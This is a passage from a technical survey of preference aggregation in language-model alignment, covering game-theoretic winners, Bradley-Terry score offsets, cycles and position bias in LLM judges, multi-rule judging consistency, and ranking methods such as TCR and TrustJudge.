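Game theory offers another goal. Two policies each produce an answer, and each tries to have its own preferred. The von Neumann winner, a Nash equilibrium of this game, is the policy that does best against its worst opponent:

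$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

In the cycle with equal win rates of 70%, the solution gives each answer a third of the time. This policy wins half of its comparisons against any opponent, whereas a policy that always gives A wins only 30% against one that always gives C. In the uneven cycle, the solution gives A and C 41% of the time each and B 18%. C has the lowest score and the lowest average win rate, but the solution includes it because it beats A, which an opponent would otherwise use to beat B.

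Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a single answer is an equilibrium if and only if a majority prefers it to each other answer. Such an answer is called a Condorcet winner. The answers it beats can form a cycle among themselves, so a cycle does not always require a mixture. Under the same assumptions about raters as before, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of answers $n$ grows. With three raters it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and with many raters almost as fast as $1/n$.

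Liu and colleagues see mixed policies as a way to preserve minority preferences, which training on a reward model can erase by converging on one answer. This protection is limited, because if 51% of raters prefer one answer to all the others, the equilibrium policy gives only that answer.

Developers often want answers to do well on several criteria at once, which creates a further problem. Combining criteria into one verdict can itself produce a cycle, just as combining voters does. Keeping them separate leads to the Blackwell winner, which maximises the win rate against the worst opponent on the worst criterion:

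$$\max_{\pi}\min_{k}\min_{\pi'}P_k(\pi\succ\pi').$$

When there are several criteria, unlike when there is only one, it matters which player has to commit to a policy first. Suppose answer A always wins on one criterion and answer B always wins on another. If our policy commits first, its best choice is to give each answer half the time. An opponent can then always give A, and our policy wins only 25% of the time on the first criterion. If the opponent commits first, our policy can copy it and win 50% of the time on both criteria. Methods that find an equilibrium by having a policy play against itself rely on the order not mattering, so their guarantees don't hold with several criteria.

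In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by penalizing the opponent for moving away from a fixed reference model. The opponent's best reply then has an explicit formula, which reweights the reference model's answers toward those that our policy tends to lose against. Their method, PROSPER, needs to train only one model. For each prompt, it finds the criterion on which the policy does worst and improves the policy on that criterion.

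A language model served as the judge, with a separate checklist for each prompt, and its preferences were tested for consistency on 100 new prompts. In one condition the judge gave a single verdict on the whole checklist, and in the other it judged each item separately. Separate judgments produced fewer cycles and more often left a Condorcet winner, but some cycles remained and some prompts still had no winner. Both problems became more common as the number of answers per prompt grew. Some of this increase is expected, because more answers contain more triples that could form a cycle.

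On Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.4 before training and 49.2 after PROSPER. An earlier method that combines the checklist scores into a weighted sum reached 42.5. That method scores answers one at a time, whereas PROSPER compares them, so the gap can't be attributed to the Blackwell objective alone. A version of PROSPER that gives a single verdict for the whole checklist is a closer control. Keeping the criteria separate helped on Arena-Hard, where the single-verdict version scored 44.2, but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval, where that version scored 55.3 and the full method 55.4.

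### Scores on different prompts

Even when preferences form a perfect ranking, the Bradley-Terry loss leaves part of the score undetermined. It depends only on the gap between two answers to the same prompt, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, so each prompt can have its own offset $c(x)$ without changing the loss:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x).$$

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) accordingly proves that such models can approximate the true reward only up to an additive constant.

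Whether this causes trouble depends on how developers use the scores. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 12 and 10, and two answers to another score 3 and −1. A filter that keeps everything above 5 would keep both answers to the first prompt, including the worse one, and neither answer to the second. But an offset does not change which policy has the highest expected reward, because it adds the same amount to every answer to a given prompt. Some training methods also subtract the average score of other answers to the same prompt, which cancels the offset.

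Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, propose a penalty that bears on these offsets, although they designed it for another purpose. They found that Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of a network's internal vectors vary widely, and argue that this leads to poor results on new data. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a multiple $\lambda$ of

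$$\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\big(r(x_i,y_i^w)+r(x_i,y_i^l)\big)\right)^2$$

to the loss, where $|B|$ is the number of comparisons in the batch. The expression in brackets is the average score in the batch. This makes the loss coupled, because the push on each score depends on all the others.

The penalty does not centre each prompt. If the answers to one prompt average 5 and those to another average −5, the two cancel. Over many random batches, however, the expected penalty is

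$$\mu^2+\frac{V}{|B|},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average score and $V$ is the variance of the average score between comparisons. BSR therefore does discourage differences in offset, but with a weight that shrinks as the batch grows. With 64 comparisons per batch, the weight on $V$ is 1/64 of the weight on $\mu^2$.

It also places no direct limit on the gap between two answers' scores, so scores of 10 and −10, which average to zero, incur no penalty. Hong and colleagues write that BSR restrains extreme scores, and they give a gradient for each score that is proportional to that score. That is the gradient of a per-example penalty on the average squared score. The gradient of the formula above is proportional to the batch average and is the same for every answer.

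With one comparison per batch, the penalty would fix the midpoint of each pair's two scores at zero. *BaseReward* (2025) describes tests of such a per-example penalty, on the squared sum of the two scores, for a reward model that handles images and text. The model's default training does not include the penalty.

Hong and colleagues tested BSR on an 8-billion-parameter reward model with RM-Bench, which includes pairs with subtle differences:

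| Weight $\lambda$ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

BSR raised accuracy on hard pairs, lowered it on easy ones, and left overall accuracy unchanged. Hong and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because earlier research found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a trained policy performs. With $\lambda=0.001$, answers from a policy trained on the BSR reward model had an average length of 1,337, compared with 2,180 for a policy trained without BSR. The BSR policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the other policy.

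BSR must have produced these gains by changing what the network learned about the differences between answers, not by improving the offsets. RM-Bench compares answers to the same prompt, and the policy training used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other answers to that prompt, so the offset cancels in both.

Even exact centring, where the scores for each prompt's answers average zero, would not make the scores an absolute measure of quality. A mediocre answer to a prompt with terrible alternatives could still outscore an excellent answer to a prompt whose alternatives were even better. To place answers to different prompts on one scale, developers need labels that compare answers across prompts or rate each answer against a fixed standard.

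## Contradictions among a judge model's verdicts

A judge model that compares answers in pairs doesn't give each answer a single score, which is what keeps a reward model's preferences free of cycles. Three answers form three pairs, each judged in a separate call, and each pair can be shown in two orders, so there are six possible prompts. With two possible verdicts per prompt, there are 64 combinations, and only six of them match a ranking of the three answers. The procedure doesn't rule out the other 58, because each verdict depends only on the judge's parameters, its own prompt and the randomness of sampling. Since the calls share the same parameters, their verdicts are likely to agree when one answer is clearly better.

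Besides order effects and cycles, the resulting contradictions can include scores that disagree with the judge's choices between the same answers, and a verdict on a list of rules that disagrees with its verdicts on the individual rules.

### Verdicts that change with answer order

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three judge models on questions that need a multi-sentence explanation, using pairs of answers that people had already compared. Swapping the order of the two answers lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.7 for Llama 4 Scout, and raised it by 0.5 for GPT-4o. These changes in accuracy can understate the effect of order, because verdicts that flip from right to wrong cancel those that flip from wrong to right. For example, if 200 of 1,000 verdicts flipped, half in each direction, accuracy would not change.

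Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three models' answers to each AlpacaEval instruction in pairs. For more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts depended on which answer came first, while GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent.

The usual precaution is to run both orders and combine the results, and the method of combining them matters. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. The two verdicts cancel to a tie, but the average probability is 65% in A's favour. In one test in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% with combined verdicts and 73.1% with probabilities combined first. A pair of contradictory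 verdicts can therefore still contain information about quality. For GPT-4o the gain was only 0.3 points.

Combining the two orders leaves one result per pair. It does not stop three such results from forming a cycle.

### Counting cycles

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a measure of how cyclic a set of comparisons is. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply it to judge models. Suppose the judge has compared every pair among $n$ answers, without ties, and answer $i$ has won $s_i$ comparisons. In any three answers that do not form a cycle, exactly one beats both of the others. Answer $i$ does so in $\binom{s_i}{2}$ triples, so the number of cyclic triples is

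$$T=\binom{n}{3}-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{s_i}{2}.$$

The coefficient of consistency compares this number with the largest possible one:

$$\zeta=1-\frac{T}{T_{\max}},\qquad T_{\max}=\begin{cases}(n^3-n)/24 & n\text{ odd}\\(n^3-4n)/24 & n\text{ even.}\end{cases}$$

The coefficient $\zeta$ is 1 if there are no cyclic triples and 0 if there are as many as possible. For example, five answers with 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins form ten triples, of which $3+3+1+0+0=7$ are not cyclic. That leaves three cyclic triples out of a possible five, so $\zeta=1-3/5=0.4$.

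This is slightly worse than chance. A judge that tosses a coin makes a quarter of all triples cyclic on average, or 2.5 out of ten, which gives an average $\zeta$ of 0.5. The chance level depends on the number of answers. A coin-tossing judge averages 0.75 with three answers but only 0.09 with 30, so a coefficient of 0.5 would be below chance for three answers and well above it for 30.

### Close answers and position bias

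Xu and colleagues tested whether cycles become more common as answers get closer in quality. They chose four sets of three models based on the performance gaps between the models. They gave the judge each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged its probabilities. The table gives the share of instructions on which the three resulting preferences were not transitive.

| Gap between best and middle model | Gap between middle and worst model | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
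|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Large | Small | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Small | Large | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Small | Small | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-4-Turbo's contradiction rate was highest when all three models were close, but a small gap between the top two made no difference by itself. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates stayed slightly below the 25% expected from random verdicts, regardless of the gaps. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not distinguish the answers and that its verdicts mostly reflected its biases.

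Position bias can cause cycles. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer in a pair. If A comes before B in one comparison, B before C in another, and C before A in a third, its verdicts form a cycle. If every pair is presented in alphabetical order, the same judge never produces a cycle, although its verdicts still don't depend on the quality of the answers.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles (A beats B, B beats C, but C beats A) were more common where the order of the two answers affected the verdict, and they increased with the size of that effect. Averaging the results from both orders, instead of picking one order at random, reduced cycles by 17% to 44%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased them. Averaging left many of that model's preferences near 50%, where a tiny difference decides the winner.

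Some cycles remained with GPT-4-Turbo even on instructions where the order of the answers changed none of the three verdicts, so position bias is not the only cause. Xu and colleagues think the judge's implicit criteria can produce a rock-paper-scissors pattern among similar answers. This could happen if accuracy decided one comparison and clarity the next, much as voters with different priorities produce a cycle in the Condorcet paradox.

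Changing the prompt did little to help. A checklist of criteria slightly reduced cycles, while letting the judge declare ties increased both cycles and position bias. Step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased cycles. But Wang and colleagues found that it made severe position bias more common, so its effect seems to depend on the judge and the setup.

The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged preferences over all instructions and compared 20 models by their win rates, but the win rates still did not fit a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

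Such mismatches matter because AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. They then compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the Kendall rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.821 to 0.863. Part of the gain may come from using many more comparisons.

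### Why published rates differ

Jahan and colleagues found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Although these rates differed threefold, all three models agreed with people on 68% to 69% of pairs. GPT-4o was still biased despite its low cycle rate. When it disagreed with the human choice, it picked the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases.

These rates may leave out some triples. Jahan and colleagues class a triple as untestable if one answer wins the first two comparisons, because the third then cannot complete a cycle. If they excluded such triples from the total, a judge choosing at random would produce cycles in at least a third of the remaining triples, rather than a quarter of all triples.

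The choice of denominator makes an even larger difference in a study by Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 56 triples per document. These are the results for coherence:

| Judge | Cyclic triples | Documents with at least one cycle | Cyclic triples in the worst document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.6% |
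| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 30.4% |

Llama's verdicts form cycles in 0.8% of triples but in 33.3% of documents, because a document is counted if at least one of its 56 triples is cyclic. A judge that tossed a coin would produce cycles in 25% of triples and in more than 99.9% of documents.

Xu and colleagues tested one triple per instruction, so GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate of 8.45% is a share of triples. That is about twice Mistral's rate per triple, though far below the 50% reported for Mistral as a share of documents. Even the two per-triple rates are hard to compare, because the studies differed in how similar the answers were and in how they handled answer order and repeated queries.

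Gupta and Kumar conclude from the document rates that the cycles come from a minority of difficult documents rather than from random noise. Mistral's results fit this conclusion. If its cycles had occurred independently and at random, about 90% of documents would have contained one, but only half did. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, more than the 14 expected if each verdict were a coin toss. Llama's results are consistent with random scatter, which would put a cycle in about 36% of documents, close to the observed 33%. Some clustering is likely even without difficult documents, because a single mistaken verdict can create several cycles.

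The share of documents with a cycle was highest for fluency and factual consistency, reaching 66.7% for Llama on fluency. Almost all modern summaries are fluent, so this agrees with the finding that cycles are more likely when summaries are similar in quality.

Removing the cycles did not make the judges more accurate. Gupta and Kumar reversed as few verdicts as possible to turn the comparisons into rankings, then checked these against the human ranking of the eight summarisation systems. Compared with counting wins, agreement rose by one pair of systems out of 28 for one judge, fell by one pair for another and stayed the same for two.

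### Consistent within a run, stable between runs

A judge can also contradict itself in the same way on every run. Pokharel and colleagues therefore separate consistency within a run, measured by $\zeta$, from stability between runs. A method that puts cases in a random order and answers every comparison from that order has a perfect $\zeta$ of 1, but its ranking changes with each run. Stability is possible even with a low $\zeta$, since a method that always returns the same cyclic verdicts can produce the same ranking every run.

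They measure stability with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.9 means the rankings agree on 95% of pairs.

Pokharel and colleagues tested three small open models on decisions about scarce help. The models compared people seeking homeless services in St. Louis and judged who was more vulnerable, using records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. They also judged which of two emergency patients needed attention first, using data from 500 hospital visits. Some responses contradicted themselves by naming one case in the required format while favouring the other in the explanation. The researchers used a second language-model call to extract the final decision.

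Comparing every pair would have taken too many calls, so each run used a random 40% of pairs, or about 97,000 comparisons for the families. The estimate of $\zeta$ used only the triples whose three pairs were all in the sample, about 6% of the total. The ranking came from Rank Centrality, an algorithm that models a random walk that tends to move from each case to cases that beat it. Cases where the walk spends more time rank higher. A second run repeated the procedure with a new sample of pairs.

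| Judge | Families: $\zeta$ | Families: $\tau$ | Young people: $\zeta$ | Young people: $\tau$ | Emergency patients: $\zeta$ | Emergency patients: $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.917 | 0.923 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.851 | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.896 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.793 | 0.930 | 0.839 | 0.925 | 0.819 | 0.897 |

Llama had the highest $\zeta$ and Qwen the highest $\tau$ in all three groups, and also for single adults. Choosing a model by $\zeta$ alone would therefore give a different result from choosing by $\tau$ alone. The contrast is clearest for families, where about 5.2% of Qwen's triples were cyclic, against 3.3% of Llama's, yet Qwen's two rankings agreed more closely than Llama's did. For young people and emergency patients, Qwen's lead in $\tau$ was less than 0.002, which is too small to call Qwen more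 stable with only two runs per model.

The stability figures also depend on which pairs are sampled, since on average only 40% of the comparisons in one run recur in the other. In a simulation with 30 items that isolates this effect, $\tau$ between two rankings was about 0.55 when each used a random 20% of one fixed set of verdicts, and 1 when both used all the verdicts. The average estimate of $\zeta$ stayed at 0.86 throughout.

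Pokharel and colleagues therefore advise collecting more comparisons when $\zeta$ is high and $\tau$ is low. If $\zeta$ is low, more comparisons will not make the judge less contradictory, but they may still stabilise the ranking, because each case takes part in many comparisons and individual errors partly cancel. In another simulation, with $\zeta$ fixed at 0.5, agreement between runs rose from about 0.55 with 20 items to 0.79 with 100.

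They have less support for their conclusion that the judges' errors do not depend on how far apart two cases are in the way a Bradley-Terry model assumes. They infer this because the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew, whereas it falls in a Bradley-Terry simulation with evenly spaced scores. But they varied the number of cases by taking random subsets of one set of verdicts, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of cyclic triples as the whole set, whatever the judge. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that close answers cause more cycles. It also supports their suggestion to test a judge first on a small sample. Comparing every pair among 30 cases takes only 435 comparisons.

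The contradictions matter to the people being ranked even if the final order is stable. The rank of a household that appears in many cycles depends partly on how the algorithm happens to resolve them.

### Scores that disagree with choices

A judge can score A above B when it grades them separately but choose B when it compares them. The prompts are different, and a direct comparison can bring out a difference that affected neither score.

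The difference in a judge model's accuracy under two methods sets a minimum for how often the methods disagree. On pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human judgments, Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was 71.9% accurate when it scored answers from 1 to 9 and 63.0% accurate when it chose between them. The two methods must have disagreed on at least 8.9% of pairs. GPT-4o's accuracies were 80.5% and 85.6%, so its minimum is 5.1%. The true rates could be much higher, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy difference.

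Many of these differences are ties, not reversals. GPT-4o gave both answers the same whole-number score on 21% of the MT-Bench pairs, and Llama did so on 45%. Suppose a judge assigns answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. On the tied pairs, comparing averages picked the better answer 62% of the time for GPT-4o and 71% for Llama, so using only whole-number scores had discarded a real preference.

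Scoring answers separately rules out cycles only if each answer ends up with one number. Wang and colleagues also tested a rule that compares two answers by which is more likely to get the higher score. Imagine three answers that each get one of three equally likely scores:

- A gets 2, 4 or 9.
- B gets 1, 6 or 8.
- C gets 3, 5 or 7.

A outscores B, B outscores C, and C outscores A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. The rule therefore produces a cycle, although all three answers average a score of 5.

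When a judge model's choice between two answers contradicts the scores it gives them, either can be right. On RewardBench, GPT-4o did better by choosing (90.5%, against 88.0% for average scores), while Llama did better by scoring (79.3%, against 74.2% for choosing). A method called TrustJudge is designed to reduce such contradictions.

### One verdict on many rules

Some developers give a judge a list of rules and ask whether a response breaks any of them. If breaking one rule counts as breaking the set, the verdict on the whole list should match the most severe verdict on any single rule. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, write a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0, and call a judge inconsistent on a conversation $s$ if

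$$Y_C(s)\neq\max_{c_i\in C}Y_{c_i}(s),$$

where $Y_C$ is the verdict on the whole set $C$ and $Y_{c_i}$ is the verdict on rule $c_i$ in a separate call.

Six judge models evaluated 500 conversations using 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the response suggests a dose and a trial of a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it was given all 57 rules.

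Such contradictions affected roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of this increase would occur even if the other rules had no influence on the judge. If each separate call had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, 2% of conversations with two rules would have at least one false report, compared with 44% with 57. The rates for different list lengths therefore have different chance levels, as do the rates for triples and documents.

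Results for individual rules give better evidence that the list changes the judge's reading. Random errors alone would not make a rule's average violation rate differ between the two settings, but the rate differed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge. It was almost always lower when the judge was given the whole list. Many of the largest drops were for rules about style, such as being warm or concise, but all six judges also reported fewer violations of a rule against pursuing objectives that nobody had given the model.

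Liao and colleagues also had the judges give a verdict on every rule and then an overall verdict, all in a single response. The overall verdict almost always matched the rule verdicts in that response. The judges could therefore combine verdicts correctly, and the contradiction arose because they judged the rules differently in separate calls. Within one response, unlike across separate calls, each verdict can depend on the earlier ones. Requiring the full list of verdicts did not reliably make the overall verdict more consistent with the rule verdicts from separate calls, since the inconsistency fell for three judges and rose for two.

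A separate call can give the wrong verdict because one rule can legitimately limit another, which is why lawyers read a statute as a whole. The original Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, so Liao and colleagues repeated the test with those ranks included. Inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two and did not change significantly for one. They then counted missed violations only for the highest-ranking rules, which no other rule may override. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of conversations, so legitimate exceptions explain only part of the problem. Training one of the judges reduced its inconsistency, and so did rewriting the rules with explicit priorities and exemptions, which suggests that the judge's reasoning and the wording of the rules both contribute.

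## Aggregating verdicts and ranking answers jointly

Leaderboards and training runs need a ranking even when a judge's verdicts contain cycles. Several methods produce one without changing the judge's parameters, and the simplest discards a few verdicts.

### Removing the fewest verdicts

Pairwise comparisons can be represented as a graph, with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. If every pair has an arrow and there are no cycles, the arrows form a ranking. If there are cycles, removing enough arrows breaks them all. The smallest set of arrows that does this is the minimum feedback arc set, and *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses its size to measure a model's inconsistency.

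Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, give an example with four answers. With their log-odds divided by ten, the judge's verdicts are:

| Verdict | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 92% | 2.5 |
| A over B | 82% | 1.5 |
| A over D | 69% | 0.8 |
| D over C | 65% | 0.6 |
| B over C | 62% | 0.5 |
| B over D | 55% | 0.2 |

Suppose an evaluator compares four answers in pairs. A beats B and D, B beats C and D, D beats C, and C beats A. These verdicts contain cycles, including one through A, B and C and another through A, D and C. Every cycle includes the verdict for C over A, so removing that one verdict leaves the ranking A, B, D, C. Counting wins instead would leave A tied with B, and C tied with D.

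However, the removed verdict is the one with the highest probability. A different rule removes the verdicts with the smallest total log-odds. C over A has log-odds of 2.5, while B over C and D over C total only 1.1. Dropping those two gives the ranking C, A, B, D, which moves C from last place to first. If the likelihood of a ranking is the product of the judge's probabilities for its six pairs, this ranking has a likelihood of 0.038 and the earlier one 0.009. In random tests, Liu, Chen and Yan found that removing the fewest verdicts missed the most likely ranking in 14.7% of cases with four items and 63.6% with 32.

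A computer can check all 40,320 orders of eight answers, but no known method finds the most likely order quickly for every long list. *Close and Sort* solves the special case in which the log-odds have the two-dimensional form of the General Preference Model described earlier. It adds one vector to the answers' vectors so that they sum to zero, sorts them all by direction, and starts the ranking just after the added vector. The vectors form a closed polygon when laid end to end in any order. The order's fit to the verdicts is proportional to the polygon's area, which is largest when the vectors are sorted by direction.

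Liu, Chen and Yan also examined 3,600 sets of judge data, each covering seven systems and five questions, and found a cycle in 34.7% of them. The judges had scored each answer separately, so their preferences on any one question formed a ranking. Cycles appeared only when the questions were combined, as in the Condorcet paradox. On the cyclic sets, the new method fell short of the best possible order by 44% less than ranking by total log-odds did. Across all sets, counting pairwise wins did slightly better than the new method.

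These comparisons measure how well a ranking fits the judge's own verdicts, not whether the ranking is correct. In Gupta and Kumar's study, removing cycles left agreement with human rankings almost unchanged.

### Topological Consensus Rewards

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, use this kind of repair to train a policy. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), has four steps:

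1. A judge compares every pair among a group of answers to one prompt. A tie produces no arrow.
2. A greedy rule puts the answers in order. Answers that no remaining answer beats go to the front, and answers that beat no remaining answer go to the back. If there are none of either, the answer with the largest surplus of wins over losses comes next.
3. TCR deletes every verdict that contradicts this order.
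4. Each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts, rescaled within the group.

In the example, A, B, D and C would receive 2, 1, −1 and −2 before rescaling. The greedy rule can delete more verdicts than necessary. A and B start with the same surplus, and if the rule picks B first, it deletes two verdicts instead of one.

With Qwen3-32B as the judge and four answers per prompt, up to 6.7% of groups contained a cycle. For newer judges, the rate ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such groups.

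Liu, Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user queries. Its average score on Arena-Hard over five runs was 49.1 before training, 51.6 after training with each answer's win rate as the reward, and 52.9 after training with TCR. The standard deviation between runs was about 1 for both win rates and TCR. Training with scores from a Hodge decomposition gave 52.5. TCR and win rates give identical rewards after rescaling in a group without cycles or ties, so any real gain from TCR over win rates must come from groups that have them.

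A further experiment varied the judge's prompt:

| Judge's accuracy | Groups with a cycle | Policy score with win rates | Policy score with TCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.7% | 6.7% | 50.6 | 51.8 |
| 84.2% | 6.3% | 51.2 | 52.9 |
| 82.0% | 5.7% | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| 76.8% | 2.3% | 51.6 | 52.4 |

The most accurate prompt also produced the most cycles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain that decisive prompts produce fewer ties, and so more verdicts that can complete a cycle. The trade-off is therefore partly built into the measure, since a judge that declared only ties would never produce a cycle. With win rates as rewards, the least accurate prompt gave the best policy, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. TCR beat win rates with all four prompts. The main experiment used the prompt in the top row, and both methods scored about a point higher in that experiment, but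 TCR's lead was nearly the same.

### If the cycles are real

TCR's justification assumes that a true ranking exists and that the judge gets each comparison right independently, with the same probability above one half. Under these assumptions, a verdict that wrongly puts a poor answer above a much better one tends to form a cycle with each answer ranked between them. A correct verdict can be part of a cycle only if some other verdict in the cycle is wrong.

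In simulations with 8 to 12 answers, 85% of the verdicts that the greedy rule deleted were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. With eight answers, 76% of the deleted verdicts were errors. With only three answers, a cycle doesn't show which verdict is wrong, because all three verdicts are part of it.

Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A for good reasons. Win rates give all three answers the same reward. TCR has to delete one verdict, so the rewards become 1, 0 and −1. An arbitrary tie-break decides which answer gets which reward, and over many prompts this mostly adds noise. Uneven cycles can do more harm. In the four-answer example, the fewest-removals rule always puts C last, so a policy would learn to avoid an answer that the judge prefers to A with 92% probability.

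Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TCR may discard valid preferences when answers excel in different ways. Reversing the conflicting verdicts led to a worse policy than deleting them, which they take as evidence that most cycles are random. But reversal scored 51.0 and deleting verdicts at random scored 51.6, a difference smaller than the standard deviation. Independent errors at a constant rate also would not explain why Mistral's cycles clustered in a minority of documents in Gupta and Kumar's data.

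Repeating the comparisons in both orders would be a more direct test. A cycle that kept recurring would be a poor candidate for deletion.

### Using probabilities instead of verdicts

Two contradictory verdicts can hide a clear preference, as the earlier example of averaging over both orders showed. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the judge's probabilities in two ways.

To score a single answer, TrustJudge has the judge use a 100-point scale instead of a 5-point scale, then averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The printed formula exponentiates the probabilities. Applied literally on a five-point scale, it would turn a 5 given with complete certainty into 3.5. The procedure in the accompanying text avoids this by first converting the probabilities to logits, which are the correct inputs for the exponentials.

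When the judge compares two answers, TrustJudge adds up the probability of each outcome (win, loss or tie) across both orders of the answers and picks the outcome with the highest total. The usual method records a tie whenever the two orders produce different verdicts.

Wang, Song and colleagues count a set of five answers as non-transitive if any three of them violate transitivity:

| Judge | Usual method | TrustJudge | Fall in percentage points |
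|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.69% | 17.76% | 36.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.03% | 8.46% | 28.57 |
| GPT-4o | 24.33% | 6.01% | 18.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.22% | 4.40% | 10.82 |

Most of the violations came from ties rather than cycles of strict preferences. The measure counts a violation when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A does not tie with C. This can happen even when the answers' qualities form a ranking. Suppose three answers have qualities of 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8, and a judge declares a tie whenever the difference is below 0.5. The judge will tie the first two and the last two but prefer the third to the first. Much of the improvement therefore comes from replacing ties with winners.

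Agreement with the human-checked labels also rose, by between 1.2 and 6.9 points. Where the label names a winner, a tie counts as wrong, so even breaking ties by coin toss would raise this score. Policy training results give some support to the scoring step. Policies trained on preference pairs chosen using TrustJudge's 100-point scores did better than those trained on pairs chosen using whole-number scores out of 5, with length-adjusted win rates of 20.5% against 19.1% for a Llama model and 18.5% against 16.8% for a Qwen model.

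### Juries with unequal weights

Averaging the probabilities of several judges gives a careless judge as much influence as a careful one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate each judge's reliability from the comparisons alone, without human labels. They extend the Bradley-Terry model so that judge $k$ prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i-r_j}{d_k}\right).$$

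All judges share the scores $r$, but each has its own $d_k$. When two scores differ by 1, a judge with $d_k=0.5$ should prefer the better answer with 88% probability, and a judge with $d_k=2$ with 62%. Fitting the model estimates the scores and the $d_k$ together. A judge whose probabilities don't fit the shared scale gets a large $d_k$ and therefore has less influence on the scores, because influence is proportional to $1/d_k$.

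They tested eight small open models as judges on SummEval, which has human scores for 16 summaries of each of 100 articles. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.452 for averaged probabilities, 0.494 for a Bradley-Terry model that weighted the judges equally, and 0.505 when the weights were estimated. Most of the gain came from putting the summaries on one scale. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 with its own Bradley-Terry model, so the weighted jury's main advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which judge was best.

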